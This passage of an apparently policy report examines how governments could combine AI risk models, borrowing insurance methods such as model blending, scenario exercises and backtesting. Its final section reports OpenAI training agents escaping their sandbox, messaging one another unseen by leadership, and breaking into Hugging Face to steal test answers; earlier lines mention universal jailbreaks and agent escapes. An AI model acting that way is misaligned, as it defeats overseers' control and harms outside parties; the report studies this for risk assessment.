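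This rule limits the influence of outliers without requiring anyone to decide which model is best. If five models give an expected loss of $1 billion and the sixth gives $3 billion, the fund's weights produce $1.1 billion, whereas equal weights would produce $1.33 billion. The lower figure is better if the sixth model contains a mistake, but worse if only the sixth model includes a real danger. A model's weight can also change for reasons unrelated to its quality. If the company with the highest estimate revises it to just below the second highest, the model that had been second highest becomes the highest, and its weight drops from 15% to 5%.

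The fund also publishes results that weight the models equally, and notes that these may be more stable for losses above the layer it covers. The Florida Senate's *SB 1448* (2026), as filed, would have the fund average the results of every approved model. Neither approach would let outsiders see how much the six models disagree, because the modelling companies treat their individual results as confidential. A government that blends AI risk models could avoid this problem by including a model only if its results are published.

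### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Blending works best when the models make separate mistakes, because some of those mistakes cancel out. But hurricane models are "by no means entirely independent", in Guy Carpenter's words, since their makers share scientific methods and data.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If every model has a typical error *s*, and the errors of any two models have a correlation *r*, the typical error of an average of *n* models is:

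*s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)*

Suppose each model is typically wrong by 50%. Averaging four models reduces the typical error to 25% if their errors are independent, but only to 46% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. With that correlation, even averaging a thousand models would leave the typical error at about 45%.

Agreement with past losses is also less reassuring if those losses are a poor guide to present risk. Dusseau and colleagues compared three flood models with claims paid by the US government's flood insurance programme. On average, the models predicted losses of $1.80 a year for every $1,000 of cover, while claims from 1978 to 2024 came to $1.74, after adjustment for inflation and growth. But claims since 2000 came to $2.37, which puts the models' average prediction 24% below the more recent record. Models that match the full record will tend to agree with one another, even if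 they all understate the present risk.

#### The Tohoku earthquake

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan's Tohoku region caused a tsunami that killed thousands of people and flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's official hazard assessments had not allowed for such a strong earthquake in that area, and commercial catastrophe models had largely followed them. Most of the models also left out tsunami damage.

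If every model gives an event a probability of zero, so does every weighted average of the models. Blending could not have corrected the omission, whichever method or weights an insurer chose.

Geologists had found useful evidence that the models left out: sand that a tsunami in the year 869 had carried far inland on the same coast. Comparing the models with one another would not have uncovered this evidence, but looking for what they all omitted might have. An official with several AI risk models could ask specialists who built none of them to look for missing kinds of harm before anyone averages the results.

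### Whether a blend is cautious enough

A person may prefer betting on a coin they know is fair to betting on one that might be biased either way, even if the prize is the same. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. Insurers show it too, and usually charge more when experts disagree about a risk.

Dietz and Niehörster asked how much caution about ambiguity an insurer shows if it simply blends its models. They assume that the insurer charges enough to cover its expected loss plus the cost of the capital it must hold to survive a very bad year. If the models disagree, the insurer still averages their expected losses. To set its capital, it uses the highest and lowest probabilities of ruin:

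*α × highest probability + (1 − α) × lowest probability = permitted probability*

The number α represents the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. At α = 1 the insurer relies entirely on the most pessimistic model, and at α = 0 on the most optimistic. Under certain conditions, which always hold when there are only two models, 0.5 means the insurer is neutral, a higher value means it is averse to ambiguity, and a lower value means it prefers ambiguity.

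If the permitted probability of ruin in the earlier example is 1%, the insurer would hold $46 billion at α = 0, $117 billion at α = 0.5 and $138 billion at α = 1. The frequency blend matches α = 0.5, so it is neutral toward ambiguity. The severity blend of $92 billion corresponds to an α of about 0.21, so an insurer that used it would be acting as if it liked ambiguity.

#### The results for Florida and Dominica

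Dietz and Niehörster first applied the rule to about five million homes in Florida. They put 15 estimates of hurricane activity into one simplified loss model and required the insurer to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. The total yearly premium ranged from $8.8 billion to $16.3 billion, depending on the estimate. The rule gave a premium of $11.3 billion at its neutral setting (α = 0.5) and $13.6 billion at its most cautious setting.

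When all 15 estimates were weighted equally, both blends produced premiums below the neutral one. The insurer would have had to raise the frequency blend's premium by about 15% and the severity blend's by 8% to match it. The frequency blend produced the lower premium here but the higher one in the two-model example, because the result depends on the shapes of the curves.

Whether this result holds depends on the estimates and their weights. The most pessimistic of the 15 estimates was far above the rest, and without it the severity blend came out just above neutral. In a second case, which covered 3,000 low-income homes in Dominica, six estimates differed on how well the buildings would withstand wind. Equal weighting would have given the most pessimistic estimate a weight of 17%, but severity blending became more cautious than neutral only when that weight exceeded 28%, and frequency blending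 only when it exceeded 69%.

#### Giving extra weight to the worst plausible model

The α rule's main advantage is that it separates beliefs from caution. The weights in a blend should express how likely each model is to be right, while α expresses how much the user wants to guard against the worst case. If an official raises a pessimistic model's weight just to be careful, readers will struggle to tell evidence from policy. Analysts could instead report the models and the evidence for each, and ministers could decide openly how cautious to be. A government might then use the average for its yearly budget and the worst plausible model to decide how many hospital beds to keep in reserve.

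A serious weakness of the rule is that it ignores how likely each model is to be right, so one extreme model can change the result even if almost nobody believes it. A campaign group could submit an AI risk model that predicts enormous losses, or a developer could submit one that predicts hardly any. Somebody would therefore have to decide which models are plausible, perhaps through an approval process like Florida's for hurricane models.

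Even the most pessimistic model may understate the risk. In the Tohoku case, relying on it alone would still have left out the magnitude 9 earthquake. Dietz and Niehörster accept that an insurer might reasonably add a margin if it suspects that losses could exceed those in its most pessimistic model.

### When everyone relies on the same model

A shared model can also make many firms fail together. Suppose ten insurers use one model that greatly understates flood losses. All ten hold too little capital, and a single flood could ruin them all. If two insurers used each of five models and only one model had this flaw, the flood might ruin two insurers, leaving eight to pay their customers' claims.

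Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, of the University of Oxford, studied this problem in *A simulation of the insurance industry* (2022) by simulating insurers that collected premiums, paid claims after rare disasters and bought reinsurance. When the industry relied on too few risk models, more insurers defaulted, more claims went unpaid and profits fell. Reinsurance reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers noted that Solvency II's demand for certified models had left the industry with few model suppliers, and suggested that regulators encourage a variety of models.

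A simulation cannot show how many real insurers would fail, but the basic argument also applies to AI. Because METR assessed four AI companies together, a mistake in its method could affect all four assessments. Blending models only partly removes this danger, because if every government used the same blend, they would all miss the same risks.

When five evaluators use five methods, their results are hard to compare. A small common set of tests would make comparison easier, as it would for developers' own tests.

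### The case for several AI risk models

At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues described in September 2026, participants moved towards the view that AI needs several risk models and that this variety is an advantage, partly because governments ask different questions. A regulator deciding whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold needs a risk model that is accurate near the threshold, and may want cautious assumptions. A ministry choosing between hospital backups and better AI safeguards needs a risk model that traces how each measure would prevent harm, but rough estimates or lower bounds may be enough.

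Models built to answer different questions are not always suitable for averaging. If one gives a best estimate of yearly damage and another is meant to give an upper bound, their average is neither. Of the two leading proposals for AI, SaferAI's method estimates yearly harm and the other estimates the probability of crossing a limit. An analyst would have to convert one result into the other's terms before combining them, for example by counting how often SaferAI's simulation gives a yearly harm above that limit.

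#### Learning from the gap

Jackson and colleagues also argue that disagreement between models can reveal which assumptions matter most. An invented ransomware example shows how an official could find those assumptions.

| Factor | Risk model A | Risk model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 150 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
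| Expected yearly harm | $100 million | $600 million |

The official can replace one factor in A at a time with B's value. B's number of gangs raises A's total to $400 million, its chance of success raises it to $200 million, and its number of attempts lowers it to $75 million. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many gangs there are, and police intelligence could help settle that. Averaging the totals to $350 million would have hidden the source of the disagreement.

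The comparison is harder if the two models have different structures, for example if one treats defenders' responses as a separate factor while the other includes them in the chance of success. Jackson and colleagues suggest that research groups could share parts of their models, such as a common list of attack steps. This would make differences easier to trace, but it would also make the models less independent, since a step missing from the list would be missing from all of them.

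Jackson and colleagues say that confidence should increase when models with different assumptions produce similar results. That depends on how much the models differ. Two AI risk models might use the same benchmark, the same few cybersecurity experts and the same language model as a simulated expert. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circular reasoning, because an AI system used to estimate AI risk resembles the systems it is assessing. Adding more risk models that rely on similar simulated experts would do little to reduce the errors those experts share.

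#### Rankings that agree when totals do not

Two models may give different estimates of a risk but support the same decision. Suppose risk model A estimates that better hospital backups would prevent $40 million of damage a year and stronger AI safeguards $25 million, while risk model B estimates $400 million and $250 million. Both rank the backups first. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals.

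This is a good reason to keep rough models, but a ranking cannot settle every decision. If the backups cost $100 million a year, they are worth buying under model B but not under model A. A national risk picture also needs to include the size of the risk, because ministers have to weigh AI against floods, pandemics and other dangers.

### What Bayesian model averaging would need

Jackson and colleagues suggest Bayesian model averaging as one way to combine AI risk models. It is a form of frequency blending in which the weights come from each model's record of predictions. The analyst starts with a weight for each model and updates it as results arrive:

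*New weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to what happened*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the analyst scales the new weights to add up to 100%. Weather forecasters can use this method because they make a prediction every day and soon learn the result. Jackson and colleagues report that it has given forecasters well-calibrated predictions with narrower ranges than those from the unadjusted set of models.

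AI disasters provide no such record. Suppose one risk model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%, and both start with a weight of 50%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the first model's weight would rise only to 55%. Reaching 95% would take about 144 years without a catastrophe. For most of that time, the weights would mainly reflect the analyst's starting opinion, even though they came from a formula.

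More frequent events are a better source of weights. Suppose two risk models predict 40 and 60 successful attacks of a certain kind in a year, and police record 58. If the attacks are independent, that one year of data would raise the second model's weight from 50% to 97%. Such data would help most with cybercrime. They would be less useful for weighting the models' estimates of a catastrophe, because a model can be right about ordinary ransomware and wrong about an attack on the power supply.

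The formula also compares the models only with one another, so the best of them can get nearly all the weight even if every model in the set is poor.

For rare harms, equal weights are a more honest starting point than precise percentages with no evidence behind them. An official could change them if one model had a known fault. The official could also publish each model's result next to the blend, and it would help to show how the blend changes under other reasonable weights. In the two-model example, the 1-in-100-year loss could be $71 billion or $117 billion, depending on how much the official trusted model B. A reader who saw this would know that the disagreement mattered more than the exact figure.

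## Whether developers' separate risks add up to a national total

Even if five developers filed honest and perfectly comparable reports, an official could not simply add up the risks. Suppose each developer puts the yearly chance that someone will use its AI model to cause a catastrophe at 0.2%. If the five risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

*1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵ ≈ 1%*

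But the danger may come from a few attackers who would use whichever model they could get. Each developer would then have estimated the threat from the same people, and adding their estimates would count those people five times. The correct total would be only 0.2%, and it would hardly fall if one developer closed down.

The risks could also share a cause. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year that someone publishes a trick that defeats all five developers' safeguards, and that five separate groups then each use it to cause a catastrophe. The chance of a disastrous year is again 0.2%, but that year would be far worse.

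| How the five risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Average number of catastrophes per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 10 |
| The same attackers use whichever model is available | 0.2% | 2 |
| One trick defeats all the safeguards | 0.2% | 10, in groups of five |

The chance of at least one catastrophe is at least the highest single figure and at most the sum of all the figures, however the risks are related. An official with these five reports could therefore give a range of 0.2% to 1%, provided the reports cover every model that matters.

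If a sixth model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and nobody has reported on it, the true national risk is between 3% and 4%. Even if the reports on the other five models are accurate, those models add at most one percentage point. Finding the sixth model would therefore improve the national risk picture more than improving any of the five reports.

### Why the risks are connected

Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the danger that one event will cause losses on many policies at once. They rely on most losses being independent, so that premiums from the many customers who have no loss can pay for the few who do. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identifies reliance on a few foundation models, the general AI models on which other companies build products, as the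 clearest new problem for insurers. A failure in one such model could lead to claims against many insurers at the same time.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of deployments. A flaw in one company's model could therefore affect every product that uses it. The danger is smaller because each company offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most application developers keep a competitor's model as a backup.

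A competitor's model is no help as a backup if it has the same weakness. Researchers have demonstrated "universal jailbreaks", which get past the safeguards of many models, and malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. Neither had caused a major loss when Trout and colleagues wrote, partly because developers rebuild and repair their systems every few months.

Targets can also share a weakness. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. If 200 hospitals use the same program, one such flaw could expose all of them. A model report would describe the model's ability to find the flaw, but the damage depends on how many hospitals have installed the program.

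An attacker may also combine models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, warn that two models with slightly different abilities can be more harmful together than either is alone. Suppose an attack has two steps. Model A gives an 80% chance of success at the first step and 10% at the second, while model B gives 10% and 80%. With either model alone, the attacker has an 8% chance of completing both steps. With A for the first step and B for the second, the chance is 64%. Neither developer would discover this by testing only its own model, and the sum of their two estimates, 16%, would be far too low.

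Some harms may come from interactions between AI agents that work for different companies. Automated trading programs have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to one another, and AI agents could set off similar chain reactions. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time. A developer could test its own agents thoroughly and still miss a danger that appears only when they interact with another company's agents.

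### How the baseline moves

Developers often assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the models available in 2023, or the models that competitors sell today. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes company safety frameworks as especially valuable where a new model does more than match the effectiveness of existing tools. Assessing marginal risk is a sensible way to decide which dangers deserve attention, but marginal risks do not add up to the total.

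Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 0.1% without AI, and either of two equally capable models would raise it to 0.3%. Developer A releases its model first and reports an increase of 0.2 percentage points. Developer B releases its own a week later and reports no increase, because attackers could already use A's. At the next review, A can also report no increase, because attackers could use B's model instead. Both reports are then accurate and add up to zero, even though the attack is three times as likely as it would be without AI.

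Small increases can also build up. If each new model raises the risk to 10% above that of earlier models, 12 releases will more than triple it (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, because each company may consider its own small increase acceptable.

A government could prevent both problems by asking every developer to use the same fixed baseline, such as the AI models of 2023. Anthropic already suggests that year as a comparison for one of its thresholds on biological and chemical weapons. Developers could still separately report the added risk over current models, which helps them decide whether to release a model.

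A fixed baseline gets harder to estimate as time passes. Jackson and colleagues point out that evidence about attacks without AI will become scarce as criminals come to use AI routinely. By 2030 an analyst may have little idea how successful a ransomware gang would be without AI. Uplift studies could still compare people who have a current model with people who have only an old one.

### How companies treat their competitors' models

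In October 2025 Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models when judging their own: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks, and both still do. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It was still using the existing one on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

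| Framework | What a competitor's model can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic may justify going ahead partly because its models add little to the risk from others | It must still report the absolute risk from its own models |
| Google, April 2026 | Google may consider the added risk of a release low if similar public models have few safeguards | This is one of several factors in the decision |
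| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | It must confirm the facts, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor |

Anthropic previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changes that approach, arguing that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* accepts that honesty about this constraint is better than a promise the company would not keep, but raises the concern that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

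One clear advantage of Anthropic's new policy for a national risk picture is that the company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on the comparison with other companies' models to justify a decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. An official could use the absolute figure and ignore the comparison.

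Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes no similar promise to report the two separately. If a Google report called a model's remaining risk "acceptable", an official would need to ask whether this was because the model's safeguards were strong or because other companies' were weak. Weak safeguards at other companies would be a fact about the whole market, so the official might count it again in every other company's report.

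Meta's 2025 framework had a more serious problem. A model reached its "critical" threshold only if a threat would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models and both applied this test literally, neither model would count as critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

#### When weaker safeguards leave the total unchanged

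OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows weaker safeguards only if the company judges that they would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Whether weaker safeguards would do so depends on how easily attackers switch between models. Suppose 1,000 attackers are spread evenly across five developers' models, and each developer's safeguards stop 95% of the attackers using its model, so 50 get through. One developer then weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 60%. The total getting through rises to 120 if no attackers switch models, and to 400 if they all switch to the weakened one.

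| | Attackers stay with their usual model | Attackers all switch to the weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| The other four keep stopping 95% | 120 get through | 400 get through |
| The other four drop to 65% | 360 get through | 400 get through |

If every attacker switches to the weakest model, weakening the other four developers' safeguards changes nothing. If attackers stay with the model they already use, weakening those safeguards triples the number who get through. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, because some criminals will look hard for the weakest model while others will use the one they have. Accidental harm grows with the number of users, because people who get harmful medical or mental health advice from a chatbot have not searched for the least safe one.

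A company also needs reliable information about its competitors. OpenAI considers "public evidence" of other companies' safeguards, which may leave out measures that those companies keep secret. If OpenAI underestimates their safeguards, it could lower its own for no good reason. A government body that received every developer's confidential filings would be better able to compare safeguards.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison is imperfect, since passengers do not seek out the most dangerous airline, as some attackers would with AI models. But it is a good reason to leave the decision about relaxing rules to a regulator, who can also act against the competitor.

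### What the filings leave out

Reports from the largest frontier developers would cover most of the AI that people use, but not necessarily most of the risk, because an attacker will often prefer a model that nobody monitors.

- **Foreign models.** A developer abroad may not file at all, or its report may reveal very little. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. These grades concern how well the companies assess risk, so an F does not show that a company's models are especially dangerous.
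- **Small developers.** A company below the revenue threshold in the US state laws can release a powerful model without publishing a risk assessment.
- **Unreleased models.** Anthropic includes an internal model in its risk reports only if the model could pose certain risks that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. That is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but an official could not use these reports to count the models that thieves might steal.
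- **Modified models.** Users can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for the versions it makes from a model below its High threshold, unless it has reason to expect a large gain in ability. A developer has even less information about versions that outsiders make.
- **The country's own defences.** The same model is more dangerous to a country whose hospitals have no working backups. Developers cannot be expected to know this, and the answer differs from one country to another.

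#### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models combine several of these gaps, since many of the best are foreign and anyone can modify them.

In UK AISI's hacking tests, two recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap may be shorter or longer for other dangerous skills, so an official would need a separate estimate for each.

A lag of four to seven months is short compared with the period a national risk picture has to cover. Suppose a closed model with strong safeguards gains a dangerous ability in January. If open-weight models trail by that much, one with the same ability would appear between May and August, and criminals could download it and use it without safeguards from then on. An official who relied on the developer's report would underestimate the risk for much of the year.

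The release would also change the baseline against which other developers measure the risk their models add. A closed developer could then truthfully report that its own model added little risk, since attackers had a free alternative.

Open-weight models are one of the easier gaps to fill because government institutes already test them. Unreleased foreign models are much harder. An official may have to estimate their risk as a range based on intelligence reports, because leaving them out would amount to treating their risk as zero.

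### How insurers put one scenario to every firm

Insurance supervisors cannot simply add up firms' worst losses either. Suppose three insurers have 1-in-100-year losses of $3 billion from a Florida hurricane, $4 billion from a California earthquake and $5 billion from a Japanese typhoon. The sum is $12 billion, but if the disasters are independent, all three would strike in the same year only about once in a million years.

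The supervisor can instead describe one disaster and ask every insurer what it would lose. If the three insurers would lose $3 billion, $1 billion and $2 billion in the same Florida hurricane, their combined loss would be $6 billion. The supervisor can add these figures without working out how the losses are related, because every insurer has assumed the same event.

Lloyd's, the London market where many separate syndicates share large risks, uses this method in its Realistic Disaster Scenarios. It specifies events such as a hurricane striking Florida or a bomb exploding in Manhattan, and each syndicate estimates its own loss. Lloyd's can then see whether too many syndicates have insured the same buildings or depend on the same reinsurers.

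In 2015 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies also modeled a hypothetical cyberattack that damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million Americans without power. They estimated the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. Insurers would have paid about $21 billion to $71 billion. A government that asked only insurers for their losses would therefore have missed more than 90% of the damage.

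The Bank of England designed its 2026 stress test for general insurers as a live exercise in which firms face a series of disasters over about three weeks. Firms do not know what will happen next, so they cannot prepare an ideal answer. The test also shows how well managers respond, which a calculation on paper would not.

#### The US terrorism exercise

Terrorism is the closest parallel to AI misuse because attackers, unlike hurricanes, respond to defences. A terrorist may choose a railway station when airports become harder to attack, and a criminal may likewise switch to another AI model when one developer improves its safeguards.

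After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress created a programme to share future losses. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the programme. The government pays 80% of the remaining loss, up to a yearly limit of $100 billion in total insured losses. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and a $700 million loss would pay the first $200 million, and the government would pay $400 million of the other $500 million.

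The government therefore needs to know how much one attack would cost all the insurers together. Every year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office gives insurers that cover terrorism a specific attack to model. Nobody has to agree on how likely the attack is, which is a great advantage because there is so little history from which to estimate that.

Catastrophe modellers are also trying to estimate how likely deliberate attacks are. *Wall Street Is Gaining Access to New Catastrophe Models* (Naik, 2026) describes a new index from the modelling company Verisk that forecasts wars. Verisk said the index would have given a 66% chance of war in Iran in early January 2026, about six weeks before the war broke out. This is weak evidence because it is a single success that the company calculated after the war had started, so for now a prescribed scenario is probably a safer starting point than a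 forecast.

### A scenario exercise for AI

Trout and colleagues propose that the Federal Insurance Office use an AI-enabled attack as the scenario for its yearly terrorism exercise. This could start quickly, since the office already has a list of insurers and a way to collect their answers. However, insurers could report only what they would pay. That would leave out much of the damage, because they now limit AI coverage to tens of millions of dollars and often exclude failures at the large model developers. A national exercise would have to include developers and possible victims as well.

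The scenario should be specific enough for everyone to assume the same attack. For example:

*Ten skilled criminals have $1 million and one month to attack a patient-record program that 200 of the country's hospitals use. They may use any AI model they can obtain on 1 March, including downloaded models and several models together. They have time for one serious attempt, and they want to lock the records of every hospital on the same day.*

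| Who answers | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each frontier developer | How likely is the group to succeed with your model, and how soon would you notice? | Tests on a copy of the hospital network, with and without safeguards |
| Government testing institute | How likely is success with open-weight models or a combination of models? | The same tests, plus repeats of some developers' tests |
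| Maker of the record program | How many hospitals run the same version, and how fast could you repair it? | Customer records and past repair times |
| Hospitals | How long could you work without the records, and what would it cost? | Results of backup drills, costs, numbers of delayed treatments |
| Police and intelligence agencies | How likely is such a group to try this within a year? | Investigations and reports of past attempts |
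| Insurers | How much of the loss would you pay? | Policy limits and exclusions |

A public body with access to all these answers would then combine them, but it should not add the developers' probabilities together, because the group will choose the most promising option. Insurers' costs for different hospitals can be added because one attack causes them all.

#### An example with results

Suppose four developers each report a 5% chance of success with their models and a fifth reports 30%. The testing institute finds that the best open-weight model gives a 20% chance, and that using it together with the fifth developer's model gives 40%. A well-informed group would use both and have a 40% chance. Adding the five developers' figures gives 50%, but that total is meaningless here.

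Of the 200 hospitals, 80 have backups that the attackers could not reach. The other 120 would lose their records for ten days at a cost of $1 million a day each, or $1.2 billion in total. If the police estimate a 5% chance that such a group will attempt the attack within a year, the yearly chance of this disaster is 2% (5% × 40%). The body should report deaths and delayed treatments separately, because a dollar total could hide them.

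The exercise can also show what each measure would achieve. If the fifth developer strengthened its safeguards enough to make its model useless to the group, the group would turn to the open-weight model, and the yearly chance would fall from 2% to 1%. No developer of a closed model could reduce it further. Giving half of the 120 unprotected hospitals secure backups would leave the chance at 2% but cut the cost of an attack to $600 million. Either measure would halve the expected yearly loss from $24 million to $12 million, but only the backups would also protect the hospitals against attackers who do not use AI.

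The police estimate is the least reliable number in the calculation. If the true chance of an attempt were 1%, the yearly chance of the disaster would be 0.4%, and at 20% it would be 8%. The body could publish this range next to the firmer finding that such a group would have a 40% chance of causing $1.2 billion in damage if it tried. It would have to keep the details secret, because criminals could learn from them which two models to combine.

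Each scenario covers only one kind of disaster, so a government would need several, perhaps including a biological weapon, a failure at a major model developer, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The government should not automatically add their probabilities, because the criminals who attack hospitals in one scenario might be the same people who attack power companies in another. Scenarios with clearly separate causes would be easier to combine.

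The body could repeat one scenario every year, so that changes in the answers reveal a trend, and keep another secret until the exercise starts. If it used only the repeated scenario, developers and hospitals might prepare for that attack and neglect others, and real attackers would have good reason to choose a different target.

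## How a combined estimate could be checked

Suppose a national exercise puts the yearly chance of a disastrous attack on the country's hospitals at 2%. If the true figure were 0.2% or 10%, it is not obvious how anyone would find out. Hurricane modellers can check their estimates against past storms and insurance claims, but the AI catastrophes that most worry governments have not happened.

### How little a quiet period shows

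If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the chance of ten years without one is about 90% (0.99¹⁰). If the yearly chance is 5%, it is still about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower estimate by only 1.5 to 1, while a catastrophe in the first year would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1.

An official can also ask what a quiet decade rules out. The highest yearly chance *p* that is reasonably consistent with it comes from the same calculation as for a series of failed tests:

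*(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 26%*

Ten quiet years would cast serious doubt only on estimates above 26% a year. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 298 quiet years. These figures hold only if the chance stays the same from year to year, but AI models improve so fast that a quiet decade would be weak evidence about the next one.

### Checks that do not need a catastrophe

#### Changing the inputs

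Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. In their ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues assumed ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Over that range, the yearly loss without AI runs from about $10 million to $410 million. Across their three estimates of attempts per gang, which range from 150 to 400, the loss runs only from $77 million to $205 million. Better intelligence about the number of gangs would therefore narrow the estimate more than better intelligence about attempts per gang. But the analysis cannot show whether the true number of gangs lies between 1 and 40, or whether the model lacks an important factor.

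Analysts can test a ranking in the same way. Suppose backups would prevent 30% of a $102 million ransomware loss, or $31 million, while payment checks would prevent 25% of an $80 million loss from invoice fraud, or $20 million, so backups rank first. If there are five ransomware gangs instead of ten, backups prevent only $15 million and rank second. An analyst could draw all the inputs at random thousands of times and report how often each measure ranks first. A ranking that stays the same across the draws may still be wrong if they all share a false assumption, such as that defenders never change their behaviour.

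#### Backtesting on ordinary cybercrime

In a backtest, analysts compare a model's predictions with what happened. They should finalize the model before they see the results, because it is easy to adjust a model until it fits the past.

Ransomware attacks are common enough that a combined estimate could be checked by counting them. Multiplying the scenario's most likely values gives about 128 successful attacks a year worldwide without AI, and about 268 with the AI systems of October 2025. If attacks are independent and the true average is 128, the yearly number will fall between about 106 and 150 in 95% of years. A complete count for one year could therefore distinguish between the two predictions.

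No such count exists, because many victims don't report attacks. If a quarter of victims report, 268 attacks produce 67 reports. An analyst who believed that half report would conclude there had been 134 attacks and that AI had made little difference.

A combined estimate can also be right only because its errors cancel. If analysts assume twenty gangs when there are ten, but also assume half the true success rate, they will still predict the right number of successful attacks. They should therefore check each factor separately where they can. Even then, an accurate estimate for ransomware is only weak evidence that estimates for rarer attacks are accurate.

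#### Controlled uplift studies

An uplift study can test directly whether a model helps people succeed at a task, but it has to be large. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 16% with it, researchers need about 490 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Developers may release a better model before researchers finish recruiting and testing nearly a thousand people. Volunteers may also differ from criminals in skill and persistence, and the study cannot measure how many people would attempt the crime.

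#### Scored forecasts

The experts behind a risk model can forecast events whose outcomes will be known within months, such as whether an open-weight model will complete a particular hacking test by June. One common score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the open-weight model completes the test, an expert who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04 and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. It takes many such questions to separate skill from luck.

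Forecasts of quantities can reveal overconfidence. The experts in the cyber study differed greatly in how sure they were of their own ranges. If an expert gives 20 ranges with 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 11 do, the analyst has reason to widen that expert's other ranges.

These forecasts need dates and probabilities, because nobody can score a forecast that says only that something will happen eventually. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that when Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, it wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. An expert with excellent scores on hacking tests may still be a poor judge of whether a terrorist group will try to make a pathogen.

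#### Reviewing the parts

Nuclear engineers also lacked data on disasters. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures and gave each a probability. Engineers can observe how often a pump fails even if no reactor has ever melted down.

Different specialists could likewise review the parts of an AI risk model. Police could check the estimated number of gangs, and companies that help victims recover could check how often backups survive an attack. AI systems are harder to review than pumps because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, they can fail in ways that hide the error. The total can be wrong even when every part is right, because the model may omit a route to disaster or treat connected failures as independent.

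### Incident reports as a substitute for claims

A collection of incident reports is the nearest thing AI has to an insurer's claims record. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that caused harm and near misses that could have. Near misses matter most for a risk model because they are more frequent than disasters. If analysts counted 50 serious escapes by AI agents a year and judged that one in 1,000 would end in catastrophe, they would expect one catastrophe every 20 years. That estimate would combine an actual count of escapes with a guess about how often an escape leads to catastrophe.

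#### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a hacking test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet and leave messages for one another | One team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
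| 4–8 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal server, which OpenAI rebuilds | OpenAI's security team, but its leaders did not know about the message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
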